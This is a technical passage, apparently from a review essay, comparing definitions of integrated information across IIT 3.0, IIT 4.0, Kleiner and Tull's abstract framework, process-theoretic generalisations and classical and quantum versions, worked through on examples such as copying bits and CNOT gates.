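This is a mistake in the wording of the abstract definition, not a flaw in IIT 3.0. PyPhi must skip the empty cut, or it could not have returned 1.92 for the three gates. In IIT 4.0, Albantakis and colleagues state that a partition has at least two parts, each with at least one unit. A single unit cannot meet that condition, yet one unit in their first example has a φₛ of 0.04, so single units need their own rule in IIT 4.0 too.

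### The null concept doubles the answer

PyPhi's rules differ from Kleiner and Tull's in how they treat a concept that a cut destroys. When a cut removes B's influence on A, A loses its cause but still affects B. Kleiner and Tull compare the old cause with the new one and the old effect with the new one, and find a difference only in the causes. Under PyPhi's rule, given in the supplement to Mayner and colleagues' paper, a concept whose φ falls to zero no longer exists, so its surviving effect should not count. The rule compares the old concept with a *null concept*, made up of the repertoires that the cut system has when no mechanism constrains it.

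For the two bits, these repertoires make all four joint states equally likely. The old cause and the old effect of A are each at distance 1/2 from this uniform distribution, so A contributes 1/2 × (1/2 + 1/2) = 1/2. B contributes the same, so Φ is 1.

| Mechanism | φ before the cut | What the cut removes | Contribution, Kleiner and Tull | Contribution, null concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | Its cause | 1/4 | 1/2 |
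| B | 1/2 | Its effect | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| A and B together | 0 | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 1/2 | 1 |

Kleiner and Tull knew about this step from the supplement but left it out because they didn't find it in the other papers they considered. But it was already part of IIT 3.0 in 2014. When a cut destroys a concept, Oizumi and colleagues compare that concept with the null concept, and PyPhi reproduces the Φ of 1.92 that they gave for the three gates. Kleiner and Tull's claim to reproduce IIT 3.0 exactly therefore fails at this step. They say one could add the null concept by marking a special point in each experience space and changing the distance to match.

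The choice between the two rules matters because they can rank cuts differently. They don't always differ by a factor of two, since a concept that a cut weakens without destroying counts the same under both. Suppose that one cut destroys two concepts, as here, and that another only weakens several, by a total of 3/4. Under Kleiner and Tull's rule, the first cut counts as 1/2 and is the weaker one. Under the rule that uses the null concept, it counts as 1, so the second cut is weaker. The rules could also disagree about which subsystem is conscious.

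Conversely, a cut can create concepts that the intact system lacks, as Mayner and colleagues note, and this causes a further discrepancy. PyPhi by default recalculates the whole collection of concepts to catch them. In Kleiner and Tull's formula, a new concept has no influence because its weight is the φ of the intact mechanism, which is zero.

### The same two bits in IIT 4.0

IIT 4.0 changes the order of the calculation. It first finds the complex using φₛ, a quantity that *System Integrated Information* had introduced separately, and then works out the structure of the experience.

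It also measures differences in another way. Langer, van Oostrum and Ay (2024), in *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework*, give the formula for the *intrinsic difference* between two distributions p and q as

D(p, q) = the maximum over all states x of p(x) × log₂(p(x)/q(x)).

The earth mover's distance accounts for all the states, whereas this measure selects the one with the largest product. Albantakis and colleagues first use it to select a cause state and an effect state for the intact system, then calculate how much a partition lowers the probabilities of those states. The unit is the *ibit*, a bit weighted by a probability.

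The two copying bits determine their next state with probability 1. Cutting one direction lowers that probability to 1/2, a loss of 1 × log₂(1 ÷ 1/2) = 1 ibit. Cutting both directions lowers it to 1/4, a loss of 2 ibits. The losses on the cause side are the same.

Definition 8 would select the smaller loss, giving 1. But IIT 4.0 first divides each loss by the largest loss that such a partition could cause in any system of that size, which equals the number of connections it can affect, and then chooses the partition with the smallest result. This keeps the calculation from always favouring cuts that separate a single unit from the rest. Here the results tie at 1/1 and 2/2, so the theory selects the partition with the larger uncorrected loss, and φₛ is 2 ibits. Neither bit has any power over itself, so the pair is again the complex.

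The next step is to find its components. A *distinction* is the successor to a concept, and A and B each have one, with a φ of 1 ibit. The pair again adds none. IIT 4.0 also counts *relations*, which are overlaps between causes and effects that involve the same units in the same states. The cause and the effect of A both concern B in state 1, so they overlap and form what Albantakis and colleagues call a self-relation, worth another 1 ibit. B has one as well. No relation connects the two distinctions, because one is only about B and the other only about A. Φ is the sum of all these values:

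Φ = 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 ibits.

The values 1/2, 1 and 4 are on different scales, so the increase does not mean that the bits became more conscious with each revision of the theory. Longer loops give a better comparison. In a ring of six bits, each copying its neighbour without error and all in state 1, the weakest cut still breaks only one link, so Kleiner and Tull's Φ remains 1/2. In IIT 4.0, φₛ remains 2 but Φ rises to 9, from six distinctions worth 1 each and six relations worth 1/2 each. (The ring with a Φ of 7.65 in Albantakis and colleagues' paper copies with some noise.) The older Φ measures only what the weakest cut disturbs, as Albantakis and colleagues point out, whereas the new one adds up the values of all the distinctions and relations in the complex.

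### What the 2020 definition still covers

Some of the changes affect only the inputs. Albantakis and colleagues now present the probabilities behind the repertoires without virtual elements, but say the probabilities themselves are the same as before. Partitions can have more than two parts, which the general definition already allows. A candidate subsystem now has two transition tables, one for effects and one for causes. In the effect table, the outside units are fixed at their present states, as in IIT 3.0. For the cause table, their probable states one step earlier are inferred from the present state. A system class can accommodate both tables, since Kleiner and Tull do not specify how a subsystem must store its dynamics.

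Other changes alter the algorithm itself.

| Step | Kleiner and Tull's definition | IIT 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Combining a cause with an effect | The smaller φ counts | Same |
| Choosing a mechanism's purview | Highest φ wins | Same, after the mechanism has selected a state |
| Finding the weakest division | Smallest distance | Smallest loss relative to the largest possible loss |
| Admitting a component | No further test | Its states must match those selected by the whole system |
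| Choosing the complex | Most integrated Q-shape | Highest φₛ |
| Relations between components | None | Part of the structure |
| Φ | Shift of the Q-shape under the weakest cut | Sum over distinctions and relations |

The intrinsic difference belongs partly to each group. An experience space can have almost any distance, including an asymmetric one, so the formula that Langer and colleagues give could serve on the effect side. On the cause side, IIT 4.0 multiplies the probability of a past state given the present by a logarithm of probabilities that run forwards in time. Albantakis and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't strictly an intrinsic difference between two distributions. Calculating it in Kleiner and Tull's framework would require each element of the experience space to include both kinds of probability.

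Kleiner and Tull's definition therefore generalises only IIT 3.0. Neither they nor Albantakis and colleagues supply a counterpart for IIT 4.0. *Measuring the integrated information of a quantum mechanism* extends the newer measure to finite quantum systems, but not to physical theories in general.

A general version would need inputs that the 2020 definition does not require. Relations depend on the overlap between two purviews, but a system class has no operation for intersecting subsystems. An abstract system also has no units to count and no size, while the formula for a relation's φ divides by a number of units and the rule for the weakest partition uses the largest loss possible for a system of a given size.

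## Building the inputs from a theory of physical processes

The general definition of an IIT contains no time, noise or physical influence, so a theorist has to add them by choosing suitable systems, cuts and repertoires. Tull and Kleiner show how to derive the systems, cuts and repertoires from a *process theory*. Their method covers classical probability, quantum theory and mixtures of the two. Its classical version differs slightly from IIT 3.0 because IIT 3.0 relies on copying states.

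### Boxes and wires

A *process* is anything that turns inputs into outputs. In *Categorical Quantum Mechanics I*, Coecke and Kissinger (2015) give the examples of a function that turns two numbers x and y into x² + y, and a program that sorts a list. They draw each process as a box, with a wire at the bottom for each input and a wire at the top for each output. Every wire has a type, such as "number" or "list", and an output can feed an input only if their types match. In the pub example, Ann's rule is a box with two wires going in, for Ben and Cara tonight, and one coming out, for Ann tomorrow.

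A process theory consists of types, boxes, and a rule that turns any wiring of the boxes into another process of the theory. It also includes equations between processes. For example, sorting a list twice is the same process as sorting it once.

There are two basic ways to combine boxes. Sequential composition, g ∘ f, feeds the output of f into g. Parallel composition, f ⊗ g, places the boxes side by side, each with its own wires. The same symbol combines types, so A ⊗ B is the type of a pair. A plain wire is the *identity* process, which changes nothing. Empty space is the *trivial object* I, and a *swap* crosses two wires. Sequential and parallel composition fit together through the rule

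(g₁ ⊗ g₂) ∘ (f₁ ⊗ f₂) = (g₁ ∘ f₁) ⊗ (g₂ ∘ f₂),

which means that it makes no difference whether one groups the four boxes by rows or by columns.

Mathematicians call this structure a *symmetric monoidal category*. A category has objects (the types) and morphisms (the processes) that compose in sequence. A monoidal category also has parallel composition and the trivial object, and a symmetric monoidal category also has the swap. Coecke and Kissinger cite a theorem that two expressions are equal under the axioms of such a category exactly when their diagrams have the same connections, so one can prove an equation by sliding boxes along wires.

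The networks studied in IIT contain loops, which the diagrams cannot contain. The diagrams can still represent these networks because the box for a network describes a single time step, so feedback appears as a wire from one copy of the box to the next.

Wires also cannot fork. If Ann and Ben both respond to Cara, two boxes take Cara's state as input, so the theory must contain a process that copies it. Classical probability has such a process, but quantum theory does not.

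### Discarding, noise and reversal

A process without inputs is a *state*, which can be thought of as a way to prepare a system. A process without outputs is an *effect*, meaning an observation. This use of "effect" is unrelated to the one in IIT. Plugging a state into an effect leaves a box with no wires, which is a number. In a probabilistic theory, this number is the probability of the observation.

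Tull and Kleiner also need a *discarding* effect for every object. In classical probability, discarding a variable means summing over its values. They also need a distance between states and a *completely mixed state*, which is another name for the maximally mixed state and supplies the noise for cuts and repertoires.

A process is *causal* if running it and then discarding its output is the same as discarding its input. In classical probability, this means that the probabilities of the outcomes add up to 1 for every input. *Categorical Operational Physics* (2019) explains the name by the idea that a causal process should not influence earlier processes. The condition is weak because it doesn't require the input to affect the output. For example, a process that outputs the result of a coin toss, whatever its input, is causal.

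A *dagger* turns each process f from A to B into a process f† from B to A, and applying it twice gives back f. For a table of probabilities, it swaps rows and columns. f† need not undo f. Ann's rule sends three combinations of Ben's and Cara's attendance to "at home", so its dagger sends "at home" to each of those three with weight 1. The weights add up to 3, so the dagger is not causal. Dividing each weight by 3 gives the cause repertoire that IIT 3.0 assigns to Ann when she is at home.

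### Systems, subsystems and cuts

Tull and Kleiner define a *decomposition* of an object S as a pair of objects A and A′ together with an isomorphism S ≅ A ⊗ A′. An isomorphism is a process that another process exactly undoes. Here both processes must be causal and preserve the completely mixed state.

This definition separates an object from its division into parts, and Φ can depend on the division. An example is the two bits A and B that copy each other, both in state 1. Their four joint states can also be described by A and a second bit X, which is 1 when A and B differ and 0 when they match. The next value of A is its present value if X is 0 and the opposite value if X is 1. X never changes, because exchanging the values of A and B does not affect whether they differ. A therefore has no influence on X, and a directed cut from A to X changes nothing. Under Kleiner and Tull's version of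 IIT 3.0, Φ is 1/2 for the division into A and B but zero for the division into A and X, although the states and the dynamics are the same.

A *decomposition set* D lists the divisions the theory will use. In both classical and quantum IIT, D comes from a list of elements, S ≅ S₁ ⊗ … ⊗ Sₙ, with one decomposition for each subset. The general definition also allows objects that can be divided but have no finite list of smallest parts. It requires D to contain the trivial decomposition (S, I) and the reverse of every decomposition in it, so D always contains (I, S), which also cuts nothing. Tull and Kleiner's formula for φ excludes only (S, I), so it needs the same correction as the definition in their main paper.

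A *system type* is a triple (S, D, T), where T is a causal process from S to S that describes one time step. To find how a subsystem C evolves while the whole system is in state s, one sets the input of the remaining part C′ to its present state, runs T and discards the output of C′. IIT 3.0 treats Ann and Ben this way while Cara is at the pub.

In the process theory, any probability distribution is a state, whereas IIT 3.0 allows only definite states. Suppose Ann and Cara are either both at the pub or both at home, with equal probability. The restricted state of each person then assigns equal probability to the pub and home, and the correlation between their locations is lost.

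A *symmetric cut* removes influence in both directions between C and C′. It uses T twice:

T^(C, C′) = T_C ⊗ T_C′,

where T_C runs T with noise in place of C′ and keeps only the output C, and T_C′ runs T with noise in place of C and keeps only the output C′. Each part of the state goes into only one copy of T, so no wire has to fork. This is why the construction works in every process theory that has discarding and noise.

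*The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory* gives a different cut for quantum systems. This cut replaces C′ with noise and then runs T once on the whole system, which also removes the influence of C′ on itself. For two qubits that each keep their own state and never interact, the symmetric cut changes nothing, so the pair's integration level is zero. If both qubits are in state 1, the paper's cut gives 1/2. A measure of integration should be zero for qubits that don't interact, so the symmetric version is the better definition.

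### Repertoires from one process and its reverse

The effect repertoire applies IIT 3.0's rule for a single unit to a purview P of any size. One feeds T the mechanism's present state and noise for everything else, then discards all outputs outside P. The cause repertoire does the same with T†, then rescales the result so that its total probability is 1. If the theory has no dagger, the theorist specifies a process T⁻ for "reversed time evolution" for each system. In general, Tull and Kleiner require only that both repertoires be *weakly causal*, meaning that they turn a normalised state into a normalised state or zero.

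Tull and Kleiner want the cause repertoire to be a process of the theory, and they say this is possible in their classical and quantum examples. But applying a process to a mixture of states must give the same mixture of its results for each state. Rescaling creates a small difficulty because it can break this rule. Suppose Ann is equally likely to be at home or at the pub tonight. If we reverse and rescale each case separately and then mix the results, the probability that Ben and Cara were both at the pub last night is 1/2. If we reverse the mixture first and then rescale, it is 1/4. The problem does not arise in IIT 3.0, which allows only definite states. In the general case, the theorist can treat the cause repertoire as a formula instead of a process, since the algorithm uses only the resulting state.

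### One recipe, three theories

These choices define a generalised IIT, which Tull and Kleiner call IIT(**C**), for any process theory **C** with discarding, completely mixed states, a distance and a dagger. Its systems are all the triples (S, D, T) in which D comes from a list of elements. Its cuts are symmetric, and its repertoires come from T and T†. Kleiner and Tull's algorithm then computes integrated information from these inputs.

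| | **Class** | **Quant** | **CStar** |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Finite sets | Finite-dimensional Hilbert spaces | Finite-dimensional C*-algebras |
| Processes | Tables of non-negative numbers | Completely positive maps | Completely positive maps |
| Discarding | Sum over all elements | Trace | Trace |
| Completely mixed state | Uniform distribution | Identity matrix divided by the dimension | Identity divided by its trace |
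| Dagger | Rows and columns swapped | Hermitian adjoint | Hermitian adjoint |

**Class** is the theory of classical probability on finite sets. Its processes are tables of non-negative numbers, and the causal ones are those whose probabilities add up to 1. Any two different elements of a set are at distance 1, so the earth mover's distance becomes total variation. Keeping the Hamming distance of IIT 3.0 requires a variant, **Class**ₘ, in which each set has its own metric.

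In **Quant**, an object is a *Hilbert space*, the vector space that quantum theory assigns to a system. For a qubit, this space has two dimensions. States are density matrices, and processes are *completely positive* maps. These are linear maps that send states to states even when they act on only one part of a larger system, though they may change the total probability. IIT(**Quant**) is the theory of Zanardi and colleagues.

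**CStar** contains both classical and quantum systems. A finite-dimensional *C\*-algebra* is, in effect, a set of matrices with separate blocks along the diagonal. If every block is a single number, the system is classical, and each block stands for one of its states. If there is only one block, the system is purely quantum. Everything else is a hybrid, such as a qubit together with a classical bit, which has two 2 × 2 blocks. *Reconstructing quantum theory from diagrammatic postulates* (2018) describes processes between such systems, in which a classical input can control which quantum process happens and a classical output can record the result of a measurement.

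Noise in a hybrid system can weight its classical alternatives unequally. Suppose a system has one 2 × 2 block and one 1 × 1 block. The identity then has trace 3, so the completely mixed state gives the larger block a probability of 2/3 and the smaller one 1/3. Every cut and repertoire of IIT(**CStar**) uses these weights.

The recipe does not require probabilities. Coecke and Kissinger mention a process theory of relations, where a relation specifies only the possible outputs for each input. Adding a distance between sets of possibilities would produce an IIT for this theory too.

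### Why the classical version is only a toy

The abstract of Tull's 2019 talk stated that classical processes yield "IIT as usually defined". The paper that followed more cautiously calls IIT(**Class**) a "toy model" of IIT 3.0. IIT 3.0 itself restricts the dynamics to those satisfying conditional independence, builds its repertoires as products and uses directed cuts.

For the two copying bits, replacing directed cuts with symmetric ones raises Φ from 1/2 to 1, even though the rest of the algorithm is the same. A symmetric cut makes both bits random, so each concept loses both its cause and its effect and contributes 1/2 × (1/2 + 1/2) = 1/2 to Φ.

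Albantakis and colleagues justify directed cuts by arguing that a group of units belongs to a system only if it can both affect the rest and be affected by it. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025) uses the same kind of partition, in which each part loses its inputs, its outputs or both. IIT(**Class**) allows only partitions in which each part loses both, which affects whether a feed-forward circuit scores zero.

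A logic gate in *Measuring the integrated information of a quantum mechanism* shows how using product repertoires can change φ. The gate has inputs A and B and outputs C and D. C copies A, and D is 1 if A and B differ. If B is 0 and A is random, C and D are each random but always equal. The simple effect repertoire of IIT(**Class**) keeps this correlation, and B's effect on the two outputs has a φ of 1/2. The product repertoire of IIT 3.0 removes the correlation, as it did when Ann and Ben both copied Cara, and B's effect has a φ of zero.

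Albantakis, Prentner and Durham call the correlation spurious because it comes from the shared input A. That is debatable, since B determines whether C and D agree. Changing B from 0 to 1 makes them always differ. Their analysis does account for B's role, but as part of an irreducible effect that A and B together have on C and D, not as an effect of B alone.

### Where copying comes in

All three features that IIT(**Class**) lacks require a wire to fork. In diagram form, conditional independence means copying the present state n times and giving one copy to each unit's rule. A product effect repertoire similarly gives a copy of the mechanism's state to each unit of the purview. The product cause repertoire uses the reverse of copying, a comparison process that keeps only matching values and so multiplies distributions together.

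A directed cut requires copying for a similar reason. If the cut removes the influence of C′ on C but preserves the influence of C on C′, the rules for C and C′ both need the state of C.

Classical probability has a process that turns each definite state x into the pair (x, x). Applied to a coin toss, it produces two coins that each have the original distribution but always agree. *Broadcasting* is a more accurate word for this than copying, because the two coins are not independent tosses.

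Quantum theory has no such process. Suppose a process turned |0⟩ into |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩ into |1⟩|1⟩, where |0⟩ and |1⟩ are the two basic states of a qubit. By linearity, it would turn the superposition (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 into the entangled state (|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/√2. Each qubit, taken alone, would be completely random, so neither would still be in the original superposition.

*Leaks* (Selby and Coecke, 2017) places classical and quantum theory at opposite ends of a scale. A *leak* is a process that adds an output to a system such that discarding this output leaves the system as it was. Classical broadcasting is the largest possible leak, because the added output contains everything about the system. In quantum theory, all leaks are constant, meaning the added output is in a fixed state unrelated to the system. Hybrid systems lie in between, since they can leak only their classical information. *Two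 Roads to Classicality* (2017) adds that **Quant** corresponds exactly to the objects of **CStar** with only constant leaks, and **Class** to those with maximal leaks.

Tull and Kleiner concede that IIT(**CStar**) combines quantum IIT only with the toy version of classical IIT, and they suggest that leaks might replace the copying maps of the full theory. This would work for classical systems, since the maximal leak is the copying map. For quantum systems, however, a product repertoire that used a constant leak would send the mechanism's state to one unit of the purview and a fixed, unrelated state to the others. Conditional independence would fail in the same way. A unified theory would need a further rule that lets quantum parts stay correlated.

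The ban on copying restricts general directed cuts but not the calculation of repertoires. A repertoire is a single state that a theorist works out on paper, and the theorist can use the description of a known state twice. *Measuring the integrated information of a quantum mechanism* does this when it multiplies the states of groups of qubits that are not entangled with each other. A cut system, however, needs a new time evolution that works on every possible state, including unknown ones, so a general directed cut needs a real copying process, which quantum theory does not have.

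### No axioms for cause and effect

Tull and Kleiner acknowledge that they place no causal requirements on the cause and effect repertoires. They write that, to deserve these names, the repertoires should satisfy axioms that give them a causal meaning and, ideally, determine them uniquely within each process theory.

Without such axioms, a theorist could derive the "causes" in IIT(**C**) from T and the "effects" from T† without changing any φ or Φ. The algorithm takes the smaller of the two integration levels and adds the two distances, so the results do not depend on which repertoire concerns the past.

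A process theory without a dagger leaves even more freedom, because the supplied T⁻ need not be related to T. For example, a lamp might always be off after each step, whether it was on or off before. If the theorist supplies the identity as T⁻, the cause repertoire of a lamp that is off now makes it certain that the lamp was off earlier, even though under T it would also be off now if it had been on.

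The requirement that T be causal does not help, because it concerns only normalisation. A better starting point is intervention, which IIT 3.0 already uses when it sets a mechanism to a chosen state and observes what follows. *Causal models in string diagrams* (2023) expresses interventions as changes to a diagram. Its causal models determine the effects of interventions, which a probability distribution alone cannot do. Its methods do not carry over directly to quantum theory, however, because they rely on categories with copying maps. *Identification of Causal Influences in Quantum Processes* (2023) is more useful for a general IIT because it treats classical and quantum causal models in one process-theoretic language. An axiom for repertoires would still have to specify which interventions count and how to treat correlations that come from outside the mechanism, as in the gate above.

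More general process theories do not fill this gap. *Generalised Process Theories* (Selby, Stasinou and colleagues, 2025) replaces symmetric monoidal categories with operad algebras, which describe composition more flexibly. The framework covers processes that take other processes as inputs, and "time-neutral" processes that do not distinguish inputs from outputs. This could extend IIT to more kinds of physics, but Tull and Kleiner's recipe would need changes first, because it derives effects by running T forwards and causes by running T† backwards, and a time-neutral process has no forward direction.

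## Choosing a quantum version and checking it against the classical one

Two research groups have worked out quantum repertoires for IIT, and their versions disagree about one of the simplest quantum gates. Zanardi and colleagues based theirs on IIT 3.0 in 2018, and *Measuring the integrated information of a quantum mechanism* started from IIT 4.0 in 2023. Some quantum gates act exactly like classical logic gates when their inputs are definite 0s and 1s, so a quantum version ought to agree with classical IIT on those inputs. Of the two, only the 2023 version does, but it covers only the φ of single mechanisms, not the Φ of a whole system.

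### The 2018 version

In the 2018 version every repertoire is a density matrix. Its diagonal entries are the probabilities of the basic states, and its off-diagonal entries record superposition between them. The repertoires are the simple ones that Tull and Kleiner build from a time step T and its reverse T†. In symbols, the effect repertoire of a mechanism M over a purview P is

ρₑ(P | M) = Tr_P′ T(ψ_M ⊗ 1/d).

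Here ψ_M is the mechanism's present state, 1/d represents noise everywhere outside M, and Tr_P′ discards everything outside P. Zanardi and colleagues compare this to a material at infinite temperature that has been cooled only in M. The repertoire describes the state of region P one step later or earlier.

They measure differences with the *trace distance*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities two states give to any measurement result. For states without superposition, it equals total variation.

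They also assume that T is *unital*, meaning that it leaves the maximally mixed state unchanged. An empty mechanism then has the same repertoire, pure noise, in both directions of time. They call this assumption a simplification, but it excludes many ordinary devices. Suppose two bits, A and B, are both set to "A AND B" at each step. Three of the four inputs lead to 00, so uniformly random input does not give uniformly random output.

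Chalmers and McQueen (2021), in *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function*, apply quantum IIT to this pair of AND gates. They argue that the pair has zero Φ in state 00, because replacing one connection with noise cannot switch either gate on. This argument is incomplete, because A does affect B. When the algorithm tests A alone, it randomises B, and A being 0 then raises the probability that B will be 0 from 3/4 to 1. A has an equally strong effect on itself, and whether Φ is zero depends on which of these two effects one selects as the core.

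### Two qubits that swap

The 2018 paper's main worked example is a pair of qubits, A and B, that swap states at every step. Both start in the same pure state ψ, meaning a state with no randomness, such as |0⟩ or a superposition of |0⟩ and |1⟩.

The effect repertoire of A over B is ψ, because B takes on A's state. φ is 1/2 for each qubit and zero for the pair, the same as for two classical bits that copy each other. These values don't depend on ψ, so a qubit in superposition has the same φ as one in a definite state.

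The 2018 version stores all the concepts in one large matrix, the *conceptual structure operator*:

C = ½ Σ φ(M) |M, α⟩⟨M, α| ⊗ ρ_α(M).

The sum runs over all mechanisms M and over α = cause, effect. Each cause and each effect has its own block in the matrix, which contains the repertoire multiplied by φ(M)/2. The distance between two such structures is again the trace distance, which comes to

D(C, C′) = ¼ Σ ‖φ(M) ρ_α(M) − φ′(M) ρ′_α(M)‖₁,

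where ‖X‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of X's eigenvalues. If a cut destroys a concept, φ′ is zero and the concept contributes φ/2, whatever its content was. This removes the need for the null concept that PyPhi uses.

The cut is the same symmetric one that Tull and Kleiner use. When the two qubits swap, the cut leaves each with only noise as input. Both concepts disappear, and Φ is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2.

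*The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory* uses a different quantum cut from the 2018 version by Zanardi and colleagues, and its cut gives positive Φ to two qubits that never interact. The two versions also treat subsystems differently. Suppose a third qubit controls whether qubits A and B swap states, and it is now in state |0⟩, so they don't. *The Mathematical Structure* holds the third qubit in that state, so A and B do not interact, and their Φ is zero if the cut is symmetric. Zanardi and colleagues replace the third qubit with noise, so A and B swap half the time and their Φ is positive.

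### The same number by accident

Two classical bits that copy each other also have a Φ of 1/2 under Kleiner and Tull's definition, but this match with the quantum value is a coincidence that doesn't hold for longer rings. When three or more qubits pass their states around a ring, the weakest cut in the 2018 version isolates one qubit. This destroys three concepts, those of the isolated qubit and its two neighbours, so Φ rises to 3/4. The classical value stays at 1/2 for a ring of any length.

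| System | Zanardi and colleagues | Symmetric cut, Kleiner and Tull's distance | Classical bits, directed cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two units that swap | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Ring of three or more | 3/4 | 1 | 1/2 |

The last two columns come from applying the definitions by hand. No change of units can turn the first column into the last. Using PyPhi's rule doesn't remove the mismatch either, because Chalmers and McQueen follow that rule for the classical pair and get a Φ of 1, and the ring also has a Φ of 1.

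The middle column matters because Tull and Kleiner describe the 2018 theory as precisely their IIT(**Quant**). Whether that is right depends on which distance is used. They allow unnormalised density matrices as elements of the experience space. With the trace distance between those, their Φ is exactly twice the 2018 value, which is harmless. *The Mathematical Structure* instead multiplies φ by the distance between normalised states, which gives the middle column. So Kleiner and Tull's two descriptions of quantum IIT define different theories.

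### Power without integration

Zanardi and colleagues also measure a gate's total causal power before asking whether that power is irreducible. They take the trace distance between each repertoire and pure noise, then average over all 16 pairs of mechanism and purview for two qubits. A gate that does nothing and the swap gate both score 15/64. This makes sense because a qubit that keeps its state determines its own future as strongly as a swapped qubit determines its partner's. Only Φ distinguishes the two gates. It is 0 for doing nothing and 1/2 for the swap, provided the qubits start out unentangled.

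The third gate they test is the controlled-NOT, or CNOT. It leaves its first qubit, the control, unchanged and flips its second, the target, if the control is 1. They report a value of 11/64 when both qubits are in state 1, and conclude that an interaction can have less causal power than doing nothing.

The conclusion holds, but their definition gives 13/64, not the printed 11/64. The printed figure omits the 2/64 contributed by the target qubit alone. If the target is 1 and the control is random, the two outputs are each random but always differ, so their joint state is at distance 1/2 from noise. The 2023 version excludes terms of this kind on principle, so 11/64 would be correct under its repertoires.

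### Entanglement and scale

Two qubits are entangled when their joint state is not a mixture of separate states for each qubit. The standard example is the Bell state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. Zanardi and colleagues say that two qubits in this state have a Φ of 3/4 even under a gate that does nothing, and describe this as integration activated by entanglement.

Their own formula gives a Φ of zero instead. Their cut acts only on the dynamics, which here is a gate that does nothing, so the structure is the same before and after the cut. The figure 3/4 is the φ of the pair as a mechanism. A system class also allows a cut to change the state. If the cut also replaced the Bell state with two independent random qubits, Φ would be 3/8.

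Their results on larger systems come from tracking how Φ changes as a parameter or the number of qubits grows. One example is the *partial swap*, a gate whose action lies between no swap and a full swap of two qubits. Near either extreme, each qubit's core effect is a single qubit. In the middle of the range, the core effects suddenly spread over both qubits, and Φ jumps. This middle regime would disappear if the gate instead chose at random between swapping and not swapping, so it is a quantum effect.

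For large systems, they define a *holistic phase*, in which Φ grows exponentially with the number of qubits. This requires exponentially many concepts, so a ring or any other rearrangement of qubits cannot reach it, because it has only one concept per qubit. In their preliminary simulations, Φ grew roughly as the square of the system's size when qubits interacted in pairs, and exponentially when an interaction involved all the qubits at once.

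The proof for the all-qubit interaction relies on correlations like the one in the CNOT example. For a mechanism smaller than the whole system, the purview's qubits end up all in one state or all in another, depending on qubits outside the mechanism. These correlations involve no entanglement, and the 2023 rules set to zero the terms that the proof uses. Nobody has shown whether the holistic phase still occurs under those rules.

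### The 2023 version

Albantakis, Prentner and Durham set out to build a measure that equals the classical φ of IIT 4.0 wherever a quantum system has a classical counterpart. They changed both the distance and the repertoires.

Their distance is a quantum form of the intrinsic difference. Let ρ have eigenvalues pᵢ with eigenvectors |i⟩, and let σ have eigenvalues qⱼ with eigenvectors |j⟩. Then

QID(ρ‖σ) = the maximum over i of pᵢ × (log₂ pᵢ − Σⱼ |⟨i|j⟩|² log₂ qⱼ).

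If the two states share their eigenvectors, the sum reduces to a single term and the formula becomes the classical one. For a qubit in a definite state, compared with noise, the formula gives 1 × (0 − log₂ ½) = 1 ibit. The trace distance measures how well an experimenter with the best possible apparatus could tell the two states apart. The intrinsic difference instead selects one state, which the theory treats as the mechanism's actual cause or effect.

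Classical IIT multiplies the repertoires of single units to remove correlations that come from outside the mechanism. Doing the same to qubits would also destroy entanglement, which the mechanism may have produced. The 2023 version therefore sorts the purview's qubits into the smallest groups that are not entangled with one another, keeps the joint state of each group, and multiplies these states together. This removes ordinary correlations between groups but preserves the entanglement within each group.

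For causes, the groups come from the mechanism instead. T† gives each group of mechanism qubits its own cause repertoire, and the theory multiplies these repertoires and normalises the result. This doesn't always give a valid state. Suppose that after a partial swap, one qubit is in |0⟩ and the other in |+⟩ = (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2. Each gives a different density matrix for the first qubit's past state, and the two matrices don't commute, so their product isn't a density matrix in either order. A complete definition would need a rule for such cases.

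The grouping rule also makes φ jump. A CNOT can produce a 50–50 mixture of |00⟩ and |11⟩ with a small amount of superposition between them. Even the slightest superposition entangles the two qubits, so the rule keeps their full joint state, and the input pair's effect on them has a φ of at least 1/2 ibit. Without superposition, the rule discards the correlation and φ is zero. No experiment could distinguish the two cases if the superposition were small enough. Deciding whether a mixed state of many qubits is entangled is also an open research problem, and the published software handles only two or three qubits.

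### The CNOT test

Given definite inputs, a CNOT is the classical gate on which simple and product repertoires disagree. Its first output copies A, and its second is 1 if A and B differ. *Measuring the integrated information of a quantum mechanism* runs both the classical and quantum calculations for the input A = 1, B = 0. In both, two mechanisms have effects: A alone determines the first output, with a φ of 1 ibit, and A and B together determine both outputs, also with a φ of 1 ibit, while B alone has no effect.

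The 2018 version adds a third effect. Because it uses simple repertoires, it assigns B alone a φ of 1/2, whereas IIT 3.0, the theory it was meant to translate, gives zero.

The gate can act differently on other inputs. In the *Hadamard basis*, which consists of |+⟩ and |−⟩ = (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2, the qubits exchange roles, so B stays the same and determines whether A flips. The gate turns the input |+⟩|0⟩ into a Bell state, but leaves both qubits unchanged when the input is |0⟩|+⟩.

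| Input (A, B) | What the gate does | 2018 version: φ of A, B, pair | 2023 version: φ of A, B, pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | A controls B | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 0, 1 |
| −, + | B controls A | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1, 1 |
| +, 0 | Creates a Bell state | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0, 2 |
| 0, + | No interaction | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |

The table covers effects only. The 2018 values, and the two 1s in the last row, come from applying the definitions by hand. The units differ between versions, so only the patterns can be compared. The 2018 φ values are the same for the first three inputs, although control runs in opposite directions in two of them and the third creates entanglement. The 2023 values are different in each case. When the gate creates a Bell state, only the pair has an effect, and its φ is 2 ibits because any partition reduces two fully determined qubits to noise.

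This is good evidence for removing outside correlations. The drawback is that removing them makes cause and effect asymmetric, even for a reversible gate. B alone has no effect on the outputs. But if the second output is 1, then A and B must have differed, and this correlation counts as a cause in the theory, with a φ of 1/2 ibit. Albantakis, Prentner and Durham accept the asymmetry, which classical IIT shares, because separate units are independent once their past is fixed, whereas past states need not be independent once the present is fixed. In the 2018 version, reversing time never changes Φ.

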